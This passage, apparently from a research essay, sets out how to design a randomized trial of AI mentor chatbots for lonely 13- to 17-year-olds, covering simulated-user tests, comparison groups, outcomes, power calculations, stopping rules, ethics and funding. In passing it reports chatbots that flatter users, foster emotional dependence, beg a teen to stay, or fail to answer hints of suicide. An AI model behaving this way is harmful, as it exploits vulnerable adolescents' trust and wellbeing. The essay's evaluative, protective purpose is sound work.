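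Without special instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. The figure fell to 24.9% when instructions gave the user's age and told the chatbots to put safety first and avoid emotional dependence. Even then, they failed to respond properly to hints of suicide 52% of the time. These rates don't show how often real conversations go wrong, because the clinicians chose risky situations and a single failure in any version of a situation counted as failing the criterion.

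Testers can copy a conversation and change one reply, which is impossible with real people. Doing so revealed a weakness that matters for isolated adolescents. Without the special instructions, failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 percentage points more common when the adolescent turned down outside help than when they accepted it. A test in which users always accepted help would have missed this.

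Simulated users tend to be too agreeable, though. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 adults with 31 AI models in the same roles as customers of a service chatbot. The models cooperated more and tended to change course quietly when the chatbot made a mistake, instead of objecting, so the chatbot succeeded more often with them than with people. In a similar test, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A distressed 14-year-old is probably harder to imitate than a customer who wants a refund. Clinicians rated Mock and colleagues' simulated adolescents as mostly or very realistic, but no adolescents checked them.

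The conversations also ended after at most 20 exchanges, which Ellie might reach in half an hour. A chatbot could meet all 22 criteria and still take up the evenings when she would otherwise have made up with Jess. Simulated users are useful for screening out dangerous systems before a trial and for rechecking a system after an update, but only testing with real adolescents can show whether it helps them.

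### Participants and comparison groups

The trial should recruit 13- to 17-year-olds who have few people to talk to and who want an AI mentor. Wanting one matters because people may benefit less from an AI's emotional support when researchers assign it, as the title of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests. Waiting lists for mentoring programs would be a good place to recruit, since the adolescents on them want support and aren't getting it.

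A parent should consent to the adolescent taking part, and the adolescent should separately agree. In the four-year mentoring trial, both did so in about three-quarters of the families approached. Requiring parental consent leaves out adolescents whose parents refuse or never answer, and they may be among the most isolated.

Staff should interview each applicant and send anyone in immediate danger to clinical care instead of entering them in the lottery. DuBois and colleagues similarly let agencies exempt 32 children from their trial for reasons such as high need. Participants in every group should have a trained adult who calls monthly and can respond in a crisis. These calls resemble match support, so the trial would test an AI mentor with adult supervision, not an unsupervised app. But it would be wrong to leave isolated children unmonitored to get a more realistic result.

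A computer would then assign each participant to one of four groups. One group would get the AI mentor, and the other three would be comparison groups, each used to answer a different question.

| Comparison group | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Usual life, with a list of local youth services | Whether offering an AI mentor does any good or harm overall |
| A human peer or mentor | Whether human company would do more |
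| A chatbot that helps with schoolwork but gives no emotional support | Whether the relationship matters, or only having a useful chatbot |

Human mentors are scarce, so most evaluators would have to use peers. Staff would need to watch those pairs for signs of peer contagion.

The main analysis should be intent-to-treat, so a girl who deletes the AI mentor after two days still counts in its group.

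Members of the usual-life group will often start using a chatbot on their own. Even in the mentoring trial, 17.6% of parents in the control group said at the four-year survey that their child had met with a mentor from outside the program since the previous survey. Evaluators can't keep people off ChatGPT for years, but they can record who uses it and recruit enough participants to detect an effect despite that use.

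### Outcomes

The main outcome of a trial should not be how long people use a chatbot, how they rate it or how they feel afterward, although companies already collect the first two and often the third. Heavy use may mean that an adolescent is giving up friends, and one who benefits from an AI mentor might use it less as she finds other company. Ratings also mislead, as the gratitude of men in the Cambridge-Somerville trial showed. In a four-week trial of UK adults, Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings, which resemble the ones companies use to train models, overestimated how engaging people would later find a friendly AI.

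Mood after a conversation is a poor measure of whether an AI mentor is beneficial. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, US participants found a flattering AI more helpful than a neutral one and felt better after talking to it. But they did not feel better understood by other people, and they were less satisfied with their social lives. An evaluator using only the ratings after each session would have picked the flattering version.

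Evaluators should name their main outcome measures publicly before enrolling anyone, so that they can't choose the flattering results later. Loneliness a year after assignment would be a sensible measure of benefit, as long as participants report it before that day's first chat. Evaluators should measure possible harms separately.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Time with people | Phone prompts at random moments asking who is there, plus parents' reports |
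| Life at school | Attendance, teachers' ratings, and how many classmates name the participant as a friend |
| Dependence | Failed attempts to cut down, and distress on a planned day without the chatbot |
| Self-harm | The same direct questions in every group, plus hospital records |
| After access ends | All of these again two weeks, three months and a year later |

Parents will usually know which group their child is in, which may affect their answers, but teachers needn't know. Measuring outcomes after access ends matters because problems may begin when adolescents lose the chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the increase in sadness at parting came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. An evaluator could also randomly assign the length of the taper, giving some adolescents two weeks and others two months.

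Evaluators should state in advance how much harm they would tolerate, then check whether the results rule out anything worse. A finding of "no significant harm" is not enough, because a small trial will rarely find significant harm even if it exists.

### How many participants the trial needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and use a 5% two-sided test, which looks for effects in either direction. To meet both standards, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error (the uncertainty) of the measured difference. With *n* people in each group, the standard error is √(2/*n*) SD, so the number needed per group is 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7, divided by the square of the effect size.

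| Situation | Average effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.20 SD | 0.20 | 393 |
| Everyone gains 0.10 SD | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| Using the chatbot adds 0.10 SD, but 90% of its group and 40% of the control group use one | 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 90% gain 0.10 SD and 10% lose 0.50 SD | 0.04 | about 9,800 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. Adjusting for starting scores can lower these numbers considerably, while dropout raises them.

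Four groups of 1,570 would total 6,280 adolescents. DuBois and colleagues enrolled only 1,358 young people in their mentoring trial, although its public registration, University of Illinois' *Randomized Controlled Trial of Big Brothers Big Sisters Mentoring*, listed a target of about 2,500. A company with millions of users could recruit faster, but few of those users would be isolated adolescents with a parent's consent.

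### How an average benefit can hide harm

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Nine in ten adolescents gain 0.10 SD and one in ten becomes much lonelier, by 0.50 SD, so the average effect is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.50 = +0.04 SD. A trial with 9,800 people in each group would probably show a significant benefit, even though the chatbot had harmed about 980 of the people who used it. A trial with 1,570 per group would probably show no significant effect.

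Counting the people who end up badly off doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot would still look slightly helpful. If scores follow a bell curve, about 15.9% of the control group will score at least one SD worse than the control average, compared with 15.3% of the chatbot group. The chatbot group's share would be lower because the small gains would move more people out of this range than the large losses would move into it.

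The harm is easy to detect if evaluators can identify who is likely to be harmed. Suppose the harmed 10% share a characteristic that researchers recorded at the start, such as very weak family relationships. Evaluators would need only 63 of these people per group to detect a loss of 0.50 SD, and a trial with 1,570 people per group would have 157. But if twice as many people have the characteristic, and half of them gain as usual, the average loss among them shrinks to 0.20 SD. Evaluators would then need 393 people with the characteristic per group, and the trial would have only 314.

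A trial will probably miss harm to vulnerable adolescents if evaluators don't record anything those adolescents have in common. Evaluators should therefore name a few likely risk factors in advance, measure them well, and recruit more adolescents who have them. Family relationships are a reasonable choice, because Kim and colleagues found that adolescents with weaker ones were more drawn to a chatbot that acts like a friend.

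### Monitoring and stopping rules

An independent board of clinicians and statisticians should see each group's results while the trial is running. The company shouldn't see them, because it could adjust the product or its publicity in response. If a participant in any group is in danger, staff should respond the same day. The board should write its rules for intervening in the trial as a whole before the first result arrives.

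One rule might be to pause the trial if the AI mentor group has more hospital visits for self-harm than the usual-life group and chance alone would produce an excess that large less than one time in 40. Suppose 45 different adolescents each make one visit, 30 of them in the AI mentor group and 15 in the usual-life group. A fair coin would land heads at least 30 times in 45 tosses only about once in 56 tries, so the board would pause the trial.

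Researchers would then have to read the individual cases, because an AI mentor that asks about self-harm and alerts parents could send more adolescents to hospital without causing more self-harm. Counting the chatbot's alerts would be even more misleading, since the usual-life group has no chatbot to raise them.

Checking repeatedly also produces false alarms. If a board checks the data five times and applies the ordinary 5% standard each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Boards usually compensate by demanding much stronger evidence at early checks. They should demand less for harm, because missing a real harm could lead to deaths, while a false alarm delays a product. They should not stop a trial early for benefit. Giving the control group the AI mentor after six good months would leave nobody to compare with if a slower harm appeared later.

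Even a large trial can miss an uncommon serious harm. If 5% of the usual-life group attempted suicide during the trial, detecting a rate of 6% in the AI mentor group would take about 8,200 people per group. Detecting an increase in deaths would take far more people because deaths are much rarer.

### Whether such a trial is ethical

The main objection is that researchers would be giving isolated children something that may hurt them. The product's already being on sale doesn't answer this objection, because shops also sell vapes, and no ethics committee would let researchers give those to half a class of 14-year-olds.

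An AI mentor might help adolescents, but nobody knows whether it does. Those who want one will often use a chatbot anyway, without the monthly call from a trained adult that the trial provides, so joining the trial could well be safer for them than staying out. This argument holds only if evaluators recruit adolescents who already want an AI mentor and first screen the system with simulated users.

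Researchers should not assign anyone to use a chatbot with features already known to be manipulative, such as messages begging a 14-year-old to stay. They can study such a feature by removing it, for example by giving a random half of an app's existing users a version without those messages.

Researchers can reasonably withhold the AI mentor from a control group as long as nobody has shown that it works, and they can offer it to everyone later if it does. Some parents may still object that the control group is missing out, but the law may be a bigger obstacle. Once New York's limits on memory take effect, researchers there would need an exemption to test an AI mentor that remembers earlier sessions.

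### Models that change faster than the trial

Harm can take years to appear, as it may have in the Cambridge-Somerville trial, but the chatbot that 14-year-olds use today will probably be gone before they turn 18. Several methods reduce this problem, but none solves it on its own.

Evaluators can test features instead of whole products. For example, they can randomly assign half the participants to a chatbot that professes affection and the rest to one that doesn't. The result will still be useful when both models are obsolete, provided that later chatbots profess affection in much the same way. Evaluators should also log which version each participant used and when.

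A registry would let researchers follow participants through official records after the surveys stop. Only 37% of the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study answered a second survey, whereas Welsh and colleagues traced 96% of the Cambridge-Somerville participants after 72 years, mostly through death records. School, hospital and tax records could reveal some serious harms, but not loneliness.

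Permission to use participants' records is easiest to get at the start of a trial. In the mentoring trial, 90.5% of participating families agreed to release juvenile justice records. But participants who had since turned 18 had to agree again as adults, and the researchers got permission from only about half of those they still needed to ask. The researchers also had a federal certificate that protects them from having to identify a family in court. That protection would be at least as important for records of self-harm.

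In a staged release, a company offers a new AI mentor to a random half of the adolescents who apply and makes the rest wait. This is cheap and can involve many people, but the long-term comparison weakens once everyone has access, as it did in the Big Brothers Big Sisters trial of the 1990s after the control group's 18-month wait ended. A company could keep a small random group waiting longer if those adolescents and their parents agreed.

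Where nearly everyone already uses chatbots, researchers can study what happens when some people stop. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the trial in which US adults gave up AI assistants, expect such designs to become more necessary as non-users become rarer. Participants earned $80 for staying away for two weeks, and among those in the two-week group who finished, 81% complied fully. But people who will give up AI for $40 a week are probably not the most dependent users, and stopping is not the same as never having started. In a similar trial with adolescents, those who rely on a companion should stop gradually and have someone to call.

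After a major update, such as a new underlying model or a change to memory, the company should repeat the simulated tests. It could then give the new version to a random half of consenting users for two months while the other half keep the old one. Comparing the two groups' time with people, dependence on the AI and self-harm would show whether the update made things worse, but not whether either version was good for them.

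### Money and access to data

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI began taking applications for $5 million in grants to study how AI affects 13- to 17-year-olds. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) points out that this was three weeks after the company announced ChatGPT for Teens. Reviewers are to consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, even ones unfavorable to AI companies. That is a good criterion, but researchers who hope for another grant may still avoid awkward questions.

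The grants are also small for this purpose, at most $1 million each. DuBois and colleagues paid each family $20 for the first surveys and $80 for the four-year ones. Paying 6,280 families at that rate would cost $628,000, not counting staff. A fund financed by several companies and run by an outside body could pay for a larger trial and would make the researchers less dependent on any one company.

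Evaluators also need data that only the company has, including hours of use, dates of updates, safety alerts and, with permission, conversations. Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end of their trial to ask the adult participants for their conversations, so that they would chat naturally. Researchers studying adolescents would have to explain at the start that software will screen conversations for danger, but they could still wait until the end to ask to read the rest. Their contract with the company should guarantee access to the data for the whole follow-up and let them publish without the company's approval.
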